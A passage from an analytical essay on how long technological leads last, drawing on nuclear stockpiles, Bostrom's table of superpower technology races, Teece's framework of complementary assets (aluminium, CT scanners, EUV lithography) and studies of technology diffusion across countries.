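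The leader therefore took most of its four-year lead to get from a first bomb to serial production. After that, its lead grew. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, can be used to compare how long the Soviet Union took to reach each size of American stockpile.

| Year | American stockpile | First year in which the Soviet stockpile was at least as large | Lag in years |
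|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 11 | 1951 | 5 |
| 1948 | 110 | 1953 | 5 |
| 1950 | 369 | 1956 | 6 |
| 1952 | 1,005 | 1959 | 7 |
| 1954 | 2,063 | 1961 | 7 |
| 1956 | 4,618 | 1964 | 8 |

The first American and Soviet tests were four years apart, but the Soviet lag in stockpile size grew from five years to eight. The early Soviet figures are mostly round numbers and presumably estimates. The counts also don't reflect how powerful the weapons were or whether anyone could deliver them, and the Soviet government may not have wanted to match the United States bomb for bomb. Still, the test dates alone understate the eventual lag by about half.

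### Could the monopoly have been decisive?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to achieve one, during its nuclear monopoly and for some time afterwards. He describes two ways the government could have used it. It could have built as many bombs as possible and then threatened to destroy, or actually destroyed, the industry behind any rival nuclear programme. Or it could have used its arsenal as a bargaining chip to create a United Nations without vetoes, which would hold the only nuclear weapons.

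Both ideas had supporters at the time. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union, and the mathematician John von Neumann was, according to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a strong supporter of preventive war. Von Neumann was confident that Soviet spies already had many details of the bomb's design, so he expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb soon, and he thought that war would then be inevitable. The gentler plan became a formal proposal in 1946, when the United States offered to give up its monopoly to an international agency under the Baruch plan. Stalin could see that other members would outvote the Soviet Union, and he refused.

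The first point in the case against is that the United States had too few bombs during its monopoly. American planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400, and the stockpile passed that number between the 1950 and 1951 counts, more than a year after the monopoly had ended. Delivery was also limited because the bombs needed specially modified B-29 bombers. Fandom's military history wiki counts 46 of these from the original orders and 19 more later. They were slow propeller aircraft that would have had to get past Soviet air defences.

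A participant in Katja Grace's reading group adds that the Soviet Union had recently survived worse than the loss of a few cities. In 1941 and 1942 it lost a large part of its territory, army and manufacturing capacity to the Germans, and it recovered. He guesses that a nuclear attack would have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. Another participant doubts that the United States could have stayed dominant even if it had won.

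Not all of this counts against Bostrom's version. The figure of 400 is for winning a war against an entire country. Wrecking a young nuclear industry would presumably have taken far fewer bombs, provided the Americans knew where to drop them. Bostrom also allows time for a build-up first. The small stockpile was partly a choice, since the United States was demobilising and did not treat production as an emergency. A government set on domination in August 1945 would have had more than 32 bombs two years later.

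Even so, the actual monopoly looks too weak for world domination until at least 1948, and the American advantage in weapons was much greater just after the monopoly ended. In 1952 the United States had about 1,000 weapons and the Soviet Union about 50. If an American attack could ever have succeeded, the early 1950s were a more likely time than the late 1940s, though by then the Soviet Union could have struck back at Europe. Bostrom himself stresses that a war of conquest would have done almost unthinkable harm even during the monopoly.

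Outsiders could hardly judge any of this at the time. The United States government did not release its official stockpile figures for 1946 to 1961 until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The effect of a threat depends on what the other side believes, so a small secret stockpile may have frightened Stalin more than its size warranted, though evidently not enough to make him accept the Baruch plan.

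### Synthetic ammonia

The bomb was a military secret, but a follower might have been nearly as slow with a published idea, judging by the case of synthetic ammonia. Shortly before the First World War, the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia, which can be turned into fertiliser or explosives, by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen using high pressure and a catalyst. The principle was public, and any competent chemist could follow it.

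Haber's apparatus fitted on a laboratory bench. Carl Bosch, at the chemical company BASF, had to build a version that ran day and night. Hot hydrogen under pressure seeped into the steel of his reactors and made it brittle, until the reactors burst. He lined a strong steel shell with soft iron, which held in the gas, and drilled small holes in the shell so that any hydrogen that leaked through could escape. Meanwhile, his colleagues tested thousands of materials to find a cheap catalyst. BASF had a full-scale plant running before the war began.

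Britain and the United States both had strong reasons to copy the ammonia process once they needed explosives. Both governments started projects during the war, but neither got useful amounts of ammonia from the process before the fighting stopped. Commercial plants began operating in the two countries only in the 1920s, so followers who knew the principle from the beginning were roughly a decade behind.

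The delay was partly because the Allies had less reason to hurry than Germany. They could still ship natural nitrates from Chile, while the British navy had cut Germany off from them. Patents and BASF's reluctance to reveal its methods also contributed. But these factors do not easily explain the American wartime plant, whose builders had government money and an urgent purpose and still could not get it to work properly. They lacked the experience that Bosch's engineers had gained from their own burst reactors.

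### The jet engine

Development doesn't always widen the gap between rivals. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine design several years before the German physicist Hans von Ohain began work on his, but this head start did not give Britain jet aircraft years before Germany.

Whittle had trouble finding money, and the British authorities took little interest at first. Ernst Heinkel, a wealthy aircraft manufacturer, funded von Ohain and gave him a workshop and skilled mechanics. Germany had started several years behind, but Heinkel's experimental jet flew just before the Second World War began, almost two years before the first aircraft with a Whittle engine.

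Germany then lost most of that lead while developing a usable fighter. German engineers were short of heat-resistant metals, and their engines wore out after a few hours of flying. The main German jet fighter, the Messerschmitt 262, used an engine from a different firm rather than von Ohain's. Both countries brought jets into service in 1944, within months of each other.

Germany's large gain in development offset its late start, and Britain's gain in scaling up then offset most of Germany's gain. The final gap was small because these differences happened to largely cancel out. This shows that a determined follower can make up several years, which gives some support to those who expect small leads. But it also undermines their reasoning, because the small final gap did not result from the two countries starting at nearly the same time.

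### Bostrom's table of technology races

Single cases can support almost any view, so a set of cases is more useful. Bostrom's book lists six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed and gives the approximate gap between the leader and the nearest follower for each.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 |
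| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 |
| Launching a satellite | 1958 | 1957 | 4 |
| Launching a person into space | 1961 | 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 |

The average gap is about 26 months and the median is 20, consistent with the few months to a few years that Bostrom considers typical. He adds that lags used to be much longer. China kept silk production secret for over two thousand years, and Europeans did not learn to make porcelain until the eighteenth century, at least a thousand years after the Chinese.

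The gaps depend a good deal on what counts as the same achievement. The fusion bomb row lists a gap of 36 months, although its two dates are a year apart. The Soviet test in 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the 36 months evidently run to the first true Soviet fusion bomb in 1955. The missile row gives the year a system was deployed, while most of the others give the year of a first success. Bostrom acknowledges that such gaps are often somewhat arbitrary.

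His choice of cases matters more. He picked technologies that both superpowers considered important for military or symbolic reasons, and both succeeded in every case. A race that one side never finished has no gap to enter in the table. Landing people on the Moon would otherwise fit his description well, but the Soviet Union never did it. Including it as a gap without end would raise the median from 20 months to 36. The table therefore shows only how far behind a determined superpower was when it did catch up, which favours the conclusion that leads are short.

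A short gap between the first two inventors also doesn't show how far behind everyone else is. The Soviet Union and the United States first launched people into space within a month of each other in 1961, but China, the third country to do so, followed 42 years later, in 2003.

Bostrom doubts that lags between projects will ever shrink to nothing, even with better spying and communications. Some projects will have better staff or happen on better ideas, and a rival that has chosen an inferior approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. The uniform reactors and the heavy water are examples of such inferior approaches.

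He also points out that the earlier calculation about many rivals depends on how completion times are distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution, going from two rivals to a hundred divides the expected gap between first and second by 99. If they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the gap shrinks far more slowly. With a standard deviation of two years, the expected gap is about 2.3 years for two rivals, 1.1 years for ten and 0.7 years for a hundred. The normal distribution seems to be the better description of a long project with many steps, and Bostrom observes that any one goal seldom has more than a handful of serious competitors.

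In 2014 he thought that AI might resemble mathematical inventions more than bombs and rockets, because mathematical inventions need no new physical infrastructure. Training the largest AI models now requires a great deal of it, however. His example of a mathematical invention is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academic researchers published its two central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. One group therefore had the ideas to itself for several years, even though they required no new infrastructure.

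## Complementary assets and who can use an invention

British government cryptographers had the ideas behind public-key cryptography several years before academics did, but they kept them secret and never sold them. An intelligence agency has no customers for an encryption product and good reason to keep quiet about one. The academics who later made the same discovery were the first to profit from it. They founded a company, RSA, which *Revisiting the Entrepreneurial Commercialization of Academic Science* (Marx and Hsu, 2022) lists among the successful businesses that grew out of university research.

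### Teece's framework

In 1986 the economist David Teece published a framework for predicting whether the profits from an invention go to the firm that brings it to market first, the firms that follow, or firms that own something the inventor needs. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 paper, begins with how easily others can copy the invention, which depends on both the law and the technology. Patents protect new chemicals and simple mechanical devices fairly well, but rivals can often design around other patents at modest cost. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell the product without revealing how it makes it. Tacit knowledge also slows imitators, because they need someone to show them what to do. Coca-Cola can keep its syrup formula secret, but nobody could have kept others from using the simplex algorithm, a standard mathematical method for finding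 the best use of limited resources.

Timing also matters. When a product is new, companies sell very different designs in small numbers, so specialized factories are not worth building. Eventually most buyers settle on one design, as they did with the Model T car and the DC-3 airliner. Companies then compete on price, and those with efficient factories and good distribution have an advantage. Before that point, an inventor who commits to the wrong design can lose everything. The British firm de Havilland had its Comet jet airliner in service well before the Boeing 707, but the Comet had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland had invested so much in producing it that it could not switch to a design like Boeing's.

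The last part of the framework divides complementary assets into three types. *Generic* assets serve many purposes. A maker of running shoes, for example, can use ordinary equipment for almost everything except the moulds for the soles. With *specialised* assets, either the invention depends on the asset or the asset depends on the invention, but not both. With *cospecialised* assets, each depends on the other. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed repair shops with special skills and equipment, and those skills and equipment had no other use.

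| Can rivals copy the invention easily? | Which assets does it need? | Who controls the assets? | Who probably profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Generic | Anyone can buy them | The inventor, often by selling licences |
| No | Specialised | Nobody has locked them up | The inventor, who has time to build or buy them |
| Yes | Generic | Anyone can buy them | The cheapest producers, and customers |
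| Yes | Specialised | The inventor | The inventor |
| Yes | Specialised | Another firm | The firm with the assets |

Dow Chemical was in the third of these situations in the 1960s, when it started making rigid polyurethane foam and many small firms with lower costs soon copied it. Heart pacemakers are an example of the last. They were easy to imitate, so the firms with the best access to specialised marketing did well.

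An inventor without the right assets can try to contract with a supplier for them, but Teece thinks this is risky when the assets are specialised. The supplier may not want to pay for equipment that will be worthless if the invention fails, or it may learn enough from the work to become a competitor. Canon agreed to help develop Apple's laser printer only after Apple promised to buy a certain number of parts.

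Teece wanted to explain profits, but his framework also applies to technological leads. If everyone must build the complementary assets, whoever starts first may stay ahead long after rivals have mastered the invention. But a follower that already owns them can overtake the inventor. Suppose an inventor needs five years to build a service network, and a rival that already has one needs three years to copy the product. If both start on the day of the inventor's first sale, the rival reaches effective scale two years earlier.

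Simultaneous inventors don't need to copy each other, because each already knows the technique. Unless a patent prevents one of them from using it, differences in their assets are likely to matter more than differences in their knowledge.

### Aluminium

Before 1886 aluminium cost about as much as silver, according to the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum*. Hall produced his first metal by the new process on 23 February of that year, in a woodshed at his family's home in Ohio. He applied for an American patent in July, according to the 1893 ruling by Judge William Howard Taft that upheld it. American patents then went to the first person to invent, so Hall had to prove the date of his discovery. According to Oberlin College, where he had studied, he did so with evidence from his family and his old professor.

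Hall therefore got the American rights, and companies in Europe used Héroult's version of the process. Hall's firm, later the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa), was the only American producer of aluminium from ore for about half a century. Other American firms only remelted scrap or worked the metal into products.

Patents explain the first 20 years. Judge Learned Hand gives the dates in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), the appeal ruling that found Alcoa to be a monopoly. Hall's patent ran from 1889 to 1906. Another inventor, Bradley, had patented a way of smelting aluminium without external heat, which saved so much money that nobody could compete without it. Alcoa obtained an exclusive licence to Bradley's patent in 1903, and the patent lasted until February 1909. Bradley's invention therefore gave Alcoa its last three years of patent protection.

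During those 20 years Alcoa also secured its supply of electricity. Smelting takes a lot of electricity, and the cheapest source was usually water power. By 1895 Alcoa had begun signing contracts with power companies, at least three of which promised not to supply any other aluminium maker. By 1909 it also owned water rights along the Little Tennessee River, where it built dams, power plants and a smelter, according to Advanced Materials & Processes (2014).

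Ore was also hard for a newcomer to get, because the United States has only a small share of the world's bauxite, the source of aluminium. A contract with Alcoa restricted what another American company, General Chemical, could do with bauxite until a court cancelled the restriction in a decree published by the U.S. Department of Justice. By the end of the 1920s, Alcoa had also bought reserves in South America, EBSCO reports.

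The obvious competitors were the European producers, who had the process and the experience. Alcoa made four successive cartel agreements with foreign companies, which promised to stay out of the American market or limit their sales there. A settlement with the government in 1912 ended several of the restrictive agreements, but the tariff and shipping costs still gave Alcoa some protection. Hand concluded that imports probably kept a ceiling on Alcoa's prices, but that Alcoa could charge what it liked below that ceiling. Its share of the new aluminium sold in the United States fell as low as 68% in 1921 and averaged over 90% from 1934 to 1938.

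It is less clear why no American competitor appeared in the three decades after 1909. The trial judge in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, Caffey (1941), ruled for Alcoa. He recalled that a Federal Trade Commission examiner had found in 1929 that the company did not monopolise bauxite or water power, since the world had plenty of both. If that is right, a determined newcomer could have bought what it needed.

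Hand put more weight on Alcoa's habit of expanding before anyone else could enter. Alcoa's output rose from less than 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934. A newcomer needed ore, a refinery, a power supply and a smelter all at once, and then had to sell to customers whom a larger, more experienced company was already equipped to serve. The reward was not obviously worth the effort either, because Alcoa's profits over its whole history averaged only about 10% a year on invested capital. One company that tried, Southern Aluminum, sold what was left of its plant to Alcoa in 1915.

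The way the monopoly ended supports Hand's explanation, because competition came when somebody else paid for the plants. Alcoa could not meet military demand in the Second World War, so the government paid to double the country's capacity between 1941 and 1943. According to *Alcoa v. U.S*, a presentation by the business historian Smith (2006), the government later sold its plants to Kaiser and Reynolds, and Alcoa had to license important refining technology to competitors without charge. Hall's patent had expired 35 years before the wartime expansion began, and Bradley's 32 years before.

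Internationally, simultaneous invention did keep the lead small. Hall and Héroult's work gave companies in both North America and Europe the process, and no single company controlled aluminium worldwide. But inside the United States the next producer was about half a century behind, because the companies that could have closed the gap were foreign and faced a tariff.

### The CT scanner

A patent gave Alcoa time to build its complementary assets. The British company EMI invented a machine, but its future rivals already owned the complementary assets for it.

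Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at EMI, a company that also made records and electronics, developed the computed tomography (CT) scanner, which uses a computer to turn X-ray measurements into a picture of a slice through the body. Teece calls the scanner the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI launched it in the United States in 1973, and General Electric began taking orders for its own version in 1976. By 1978 another competitor, Technicare, had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. EMI had left the business by the eighth year after the launch.

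In Teece's account, the scanner was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed a lot of training and servicing. EMI could not provide this, could not easily hire anyone who would, and was slow to see how much it mattered. General Electric and Technicare were experienced sellers of medical equipment with good reputations for service, and they could take a scanner apart and copy its main features. Courts later upheld some of EMI's patents and the company kept collecting royalties, but most of the profit went to others.

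EMI was about three years ahead in selling a scanner, but it was behind in service from the start, and it apparently took longer to catch up there than competitors took to copy its design. The theory of CT scanning was also developed independently more than once. Hounsfield shared the 1979 Nobel Prize with the physicist Allan Cormack, who had worked out the mathematics independently, and General Electric employed neither.

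The outcome was probably not inevitable. Teece thinks EMI could have partnered with a company such as Siemens, and he calls its failure to do so a strategic error. EMI was also unlucky, because in 1977 the American government began requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment, which greatly reduced the market. Teece chose the case to illustrate his argument, so it is not evidence of how often pioneers survive. Elsewhere he names Genentech in biotechnology and Intel in microprocessors as pioneers that kept strong positions for about 30 years.

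### Bottlenecks in digital technology

Teece's original framework dealt with one invention in one product. His 2006 revision extended it to products with many inventions and to network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) adapts the framework to products such as smartphones, which combine inventions from many firms.

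He now pays more attention to complementary technologies that nobody has invented yet. Electricity, for example, was of limited use in factories until engineers developed motors they could attach to machines. Technologies with many uses tend to need many such additions, and their pioneers usually receive only a tiny fraction of the benefit. An inventor may still profit by buying an asset that the invention will make more valuable. In 1794, Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds. He spent his profits on lawsuits against infringers and died poor. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney could have speculated in land instead.

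Teece argues that most of the profit goes to whoever owns a *bottleneck*, an asset that others need and few can supply. In mobile phones, the bottlenecks are Apple's and Google's operating systems. American phone networks are just as necessary, but several companies run them and compete on price. The owner of a bottleneck may also decide not to exploit it fully. The British firm ARM owns chip designs that would take its customers a great deal of time and money to replace, yet it keeps its fees low.

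The phone industry also shows why it is risky to use the framework for prediction. In the early 2000s five manufacturers sold 70 to 80% of mobile phones, and Nokia still sold about a third in 2010. They had the technology, factories and marketing, so anyone applying the original framework would have expected them to have the advantage over a newcomer. Then Apple and Google attracted large numbers of independent software developers, and the older companies' assets lost much of their value. Teece concedes that his first version ignored time and that the bottleneck can move. He advises managers to anticipate where it will move next, but if they can identify it only afterwards, the framework is more useful for explaining past success than for prediction.

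Teece also briefly applies the framework to AI. Much of the software for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is open to everyone, so a company that wants to profit from it needs something else, such as good data, a distinctive product and, today, large amounts of computing capacity.

### Machines for making advanced chips

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. Within a few years of each other in the 1980s, researchers in Japan and the United States proposed using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a far shorter wavelength than the deep ultraviolet light used in older machines. Factories began using EUV for mass production about three decades later, and every EUV machine they used came from ASML, a Dutch company that had made neither proposal.

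Working out the principle of EUV lithography was much easier than building the machine. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors. ASML's machines produce the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin every second. American companies and government laboratories did much of the early development in a consortium led by Intel. ASML gained access to this research, but Nikon and Canon, Japanese companies with a long-standing strength in lithography, did not.

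ASML also assembled a group of suppliers and customers that would have been very hard to duplicate. The German company Zeiss made the mirrors, and ASML eventually bought a minority stake in the business that produced them. It bought the American maker of its light source outright. This is close to Teece's advice that a firm should own specialised assets if they are critical, or buy a share if money is short. Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which all wanted the machines, helped pay for the work. Nikon and Canon dropped out. With few customers and enormous development costs, a second supplier would have struggled to recover its investment.

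ASML is still the only supplier of fully working EUV machines, which cost well over €200 million each, according to Particle News' *China reportedly builds EUV chipmaking prototype with help from former ASML engineers*. It sells them to competing chipmakers, so its monopoly does not give any one of them a monopoly on advanced chips. But TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that in 2018 Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block sales to China. A sole supplier can therefore keep the companies allowed to buy from it at a similar technological level while leaving everyone else far behind.

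China has therefore tried to build its own machine. According to a December 2025 Reuters report summarised by TrendForce (2025), a prototype made partly from components of older ASML machines was completed early that year. It had been generating EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* identifies the mirrors as one of the biggest obstacles, because only Zeiss can make them with the necessary precision.

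The prototype had still made no chips in August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October, a Shanghai start-up showed an EUV light source and said that 90% of its parts were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production and says its power and long-term stability are still in question. The sources in ASML's production machines deliver more than 200 watts, and a weaker source takes longer to print each wafer. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, also judged that China remained far behind.

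China is struggling to make even the older DUV lithography machines in quantity. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that the country began producing its own advanced DUV machines in 2026. James puts China's lithography output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

If China makes its first working EUV chips between 2028 and 2030, it will be roughly a decade behind the first mass production with ASML's machines, and its own mass production would come later. By then, the basic idea will have been public for more than 40 years. Export controls and China's late start explain part of this delay, so a rival with free access to suppliers might need less time. But Nikon and Canon started early, could buy freely from Western suppliers and knew lithography as well as anyone, and they never brought an EUV production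 machine to market.

### Twin discoveries

Alcoa, EMI and ASML differed in so many ways that their histories cannot isolate the effect of any one asset. Marx and Hsu tried to make a cleaner comparison by studying academic teams that had made the same discovery.

University scientists seldom own factories or sales networks, so they depend heavily on others to put their work to use. Knowledge at Wharton describes an estimate by Hsu and colleagues that American universities collect, on average, 16% of the value they help to create. Some scientists found companies themselves, more often in places with plenty of venture capital, which is money for young companies. But this pattern does not prove that the money helps, because scientists with promising ideas may move to where the investors are. If two teams have made the same discovery, its commercial promise can't explain why only one of them founds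 a company.

To find such twins, Marx and Hsu searched a database of more than 42 million papers from 1955 to 2017 for pairs published no more than a year apart with no author in common. Each paper needed at least five citations, the two had to share half of their citations, and at least one later paper had to cite both. This left 40,392 papers. Marx and Hsu then applied Bikard's test of whether later authors cited the two side by side. Over 19 months, they collected about 280,000 of the 1.2 million papers that cited both members of a possible pair, which let them check 29,257 candidate papers. Of these, 23,851 passed, and they reported 11,923 discoveries.

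The method seems reliable. In an earlier study, ten postdoctoral researchers read dozens of twins the method had identified and found no false ones.

Marx and Hsu counted a discovery as commercialised if a start-up held a patent on it that named one of the paper's authors as an inventor, or if an author won a US government small-business research grant to pursue it. They found 139 cases of the first kind and 89 of the second. These 228 cases mean that fewer than 1% of the papers led to a start-up.

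The main difference between twins was contact with experienced founders. Marx and Hsu defined star entrepreneurs as roughly the top quarter of academics who had turned research into companies. One example is Robert Langer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has co-founded more than 30 companies, including the vaccine maker Moderna. The probability of a start-up was 4.1 percentage points higher if someone on the team had previously worked with a star, and 9.5 points higher if a star was on the team. Both increases are several times the average rate. Teams that spanned more scientific fields were also somewhat more likely to found a company, but having worked with a highly cited scientist made no clear difference.

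Nearby venture capital had no detectable effect, and neither did the prestige of the scientists or their universities. Hsu considered this perhaps the biggest surprise. It counts against the view that the team with more resources around it will be the one to exploit a discovery.

The result for venture capital is weaker than it sounds, though. In an ordinary comparison of papers, a one-unit increase in the study's measure of local investment was associated with a 0.15 percentage point higher probability of a start-up. The estimate among twins was 0.20 points, but its margin of error was five times as large, so an effect of the size found in the ordinary comparison could have gone undetected. The measure also leaves out factories, service networks and supply contracts, the assets that mattered for aluminium and scanners.

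Marx and Hsu warn that their results do not establish cause and effect. A scientist who already senses a business opportunity may then invite an experienced founder to join the team. The advantage of having worked with a star also appeared mainly in biotechnology and the life sciences. Still, the finding fits Teece's framework if experience in founding companies is a complementary asset that an inventor cannot easily buy from a nearby investor.

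The study also suggests that two teams that make the same discovery rarely both start companies to use it. One of its tests includes only twins with different outcomes, and it covers 436 papers, or about 218 discoveries. These account for nearly all of the 228 start-up cases, so when one team founded a company, its twin did the same no more than about 4% of the time.

Some of the other teams may have licensed their work to established firms, which Marx and Hsu did not count, and the founders' patents may have kept others out. Marx and Hsu also did not measure when the companies first sold anything or how long they stayed ahead, so the only team to found a company may have had a long lead, a short one or no product at all.

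## Deployment and the spread of use

By 1970 cars were 85 years old, but in 32 of the 112 countries with figures for that year, people used them no more than Americans had in 1908, when Henry Ford sold his first Model T. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures such gaps by how many years earlier the United States used a technology as intensively as the other country. This is a clock-time lead in use rather than in knowledge. Countries more than 50 years behind in electricity in 1970 had power stations, but too few to keep one 60-watt bulb burning per person.

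### Separating arrival from use

Economists used to measure the spread of a technology mainly by counting its adopters. In 1957 Zvi Griliches plotted the share of corn land that farmers in several American states had planted with hybrid seed. The share followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again as the last farmers switched. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo point out that such counts leave out how much each adopter uses the technology, so a firm with one computer counts the same as a firm with a computer on every desk.

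The economist Diego Comin and his colleagues therefore work with quantities, such as tonnes of shipping or kilowatt-hours of electricity, and split each country's record into two parts. The *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in the country. The *intensity of use* is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived, after allowing for the size of its economy. In simplified form, the curve they fit is

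log of use = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T* − *D*)

where *t* is the current year, *T* the year of invention and *D* the country's adoption lag, so that the bracket contains the number of years since arrival. For any one technology, *b* and *c* are the same everywhere, while *a* and *D* differ between countries. A larger *D* moves the curve to the right, and a larger *a* moves it up.

The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the bend in the curve indicates when the technology arrived, even if nobody recorded the date. If *b* is 0 and *c* is 1, use is proportional to the number of years since arrival. It then grows by 20% a year in a country that got the technology five years ago, and by 2% a year in one that got it 50 years ago. Any difference in height that remains after the curves flatten reflects intensity.

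Starting late matters less over time, but using a technology less intensively continues to matter just as much. In this example, a country that starts ten years after the leader has half as much of the technology as the leader in the leader's 20th year, and 90% as much in the leader's 100th. A country that starts on the same day but uses the technology half as intensively stays at half the leader's level.

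### Arrival has converged

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. The technologies ranged from steamships and railways to personal computers and the internet. The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the version published as Comin and Hobijn (2010). For steam and motor ships, which they date from an American patent of 1788, the estimated year of adoption is 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

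On average, a technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3 fewer years to reach countries, and this acceleration began long before computers. The individual estimates are less reliable than the averages. Comin and Hobijn dropped almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology because their estimates implausibly placed adoption more than ten years before the invention.

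### The intensity of use has diverged

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and also estimated intensity. It compared 17 "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world. The averages in this table cover all countries with usable estimates.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag in years | Average intensity (Western countries = 100) |
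|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones, while one invented in 1983 reached them only about three years later. Over the same period, the intensity of use in non-Western countries fell from 55% of the Western level to 24%. Intensity is measured by an index rather than a count of machines, and in the model a country whose index is 1% lower gets several per cent less output from the technology, other things being equal.

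Arrival times converged more clearly than use diverged. Year of invention explains 41% of the variation in adoption lags outside the West but only 11% of the variation in intensity. The gap in the table also did not widen steadily, since it was larger for cars and telephones than for computers. Comin and Mestieri considered whether intensity outside the West dropped just once, for technologies invented after about 1860. They found that a continuous decline fits somewhat better, but even if there was a single drop, the countries that caught up in arrival did not catch up in use.

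The effect on income could be very large. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, it reproduced about three-quarters of this widening. If the intensity of use had not diverged, the ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why the intensity of use diverged.

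Fink and his colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) have since added newer technologies, and the trend appears to reverse. Among inventions from before 1990, the gap in intensity still widens with each later one, but it narrows for three generations of mobile networks introduced after 1990. For 4G, developing countries reach 135% of the advanced countries' level. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) presents this as a historic reversal.

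The evidence for a reversal is weak, however, because the figures for these networks count the people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it, which is closer to measuring arrival than intensity of use. The study's internet figures, which count users, show the usual large gap. A technology can now arrive almost immediately where the infrastructure exists. According to WIPO, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release.

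### Rich and poor countries, and close rivals

These results are the closest statistical parallel to the claim that a small gap in ideas can accompany a large gap in exploiting them. They cover many technologies over two centuries, none selected for its dramatic outcome. They show that two groups of countries can come to receive new technologies at nearly the same time and still differ greatly in what they do with them.

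The parallel is inexact because a technology reaches a country well after it is conceived, and most of these countries did not invent the technologies they adopted. A more serious limitation for the question of leads is that the study compares rich countries with poor ones. The United States, Britain, Germany and Japan all belong to the Western group, and the estimates measure intensity relative to that group's average. The divergence therefore does not show that any of these four fell behind another.

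Comin and Hobijn's estimates allow a comparison of when technologies arrived in leading rival countries. This table gives each country's adoption lag minus the American lag. A negative number means the country adopted the technology before the United States.

| Technology | Britain, years after the United States | Japan, years after the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 17 | 88 |
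| Telegraph | −19 | 4 |
| Telephone | 18 | 16 |
| Electricity | −6 | 5 |
| Cars | 0 | 15 |
| Passenger aviation | −5 | 0 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1 | 1 |
| Personal computers | 2 | 3 |
| Mobile phones | 1 | −2 |
| Internet | 1 | 2 |

The differences were often 15 years or more for technologies invented in the nineteenth century, but at most three years for those invented since 1950. A difference of a year or two may be within the margin of error. The method can also produce large errors when early records are missing. It puts Britain's adoption of passenger railways 49 years after America's, although Britain opened the first public steam railway.

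People who expect small leads are therefore right that each recent technology reaches rich countries at about the same time. The country that is generally ahead also does not always use a technology most. The first call from a handheld mobile phone took place in New York in 1973, but by 2000 people in 28 countries, including most of Western Europe, Japan and South Korea, used mobile phones more than Americans did. Close rivals can differ greatly and for a long time in how much they use a technology, but national averages are not the best way to find these differences.

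### What a military needs to adopt an innovation

Armed forces offer a better comparison, because they watch one another closely and have strong reasons to copy whatever works. In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that their ability to copy depends on two things. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book describes these as the money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change how the organisation recruits, trains and operates.

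An innovation that is cheap and suits existing routines should spread quickly and give its first user little lasting benefit. One that is expensive but needs little reorganisation favours rich states, which may even gain power relative to others. If an innovation is cheap but needs a new kind of organisation, newcomers without old habits to unlearn have an advantage. The first successful user can expect a long lead only when the innovation is expensive and requires deep reorganisation.

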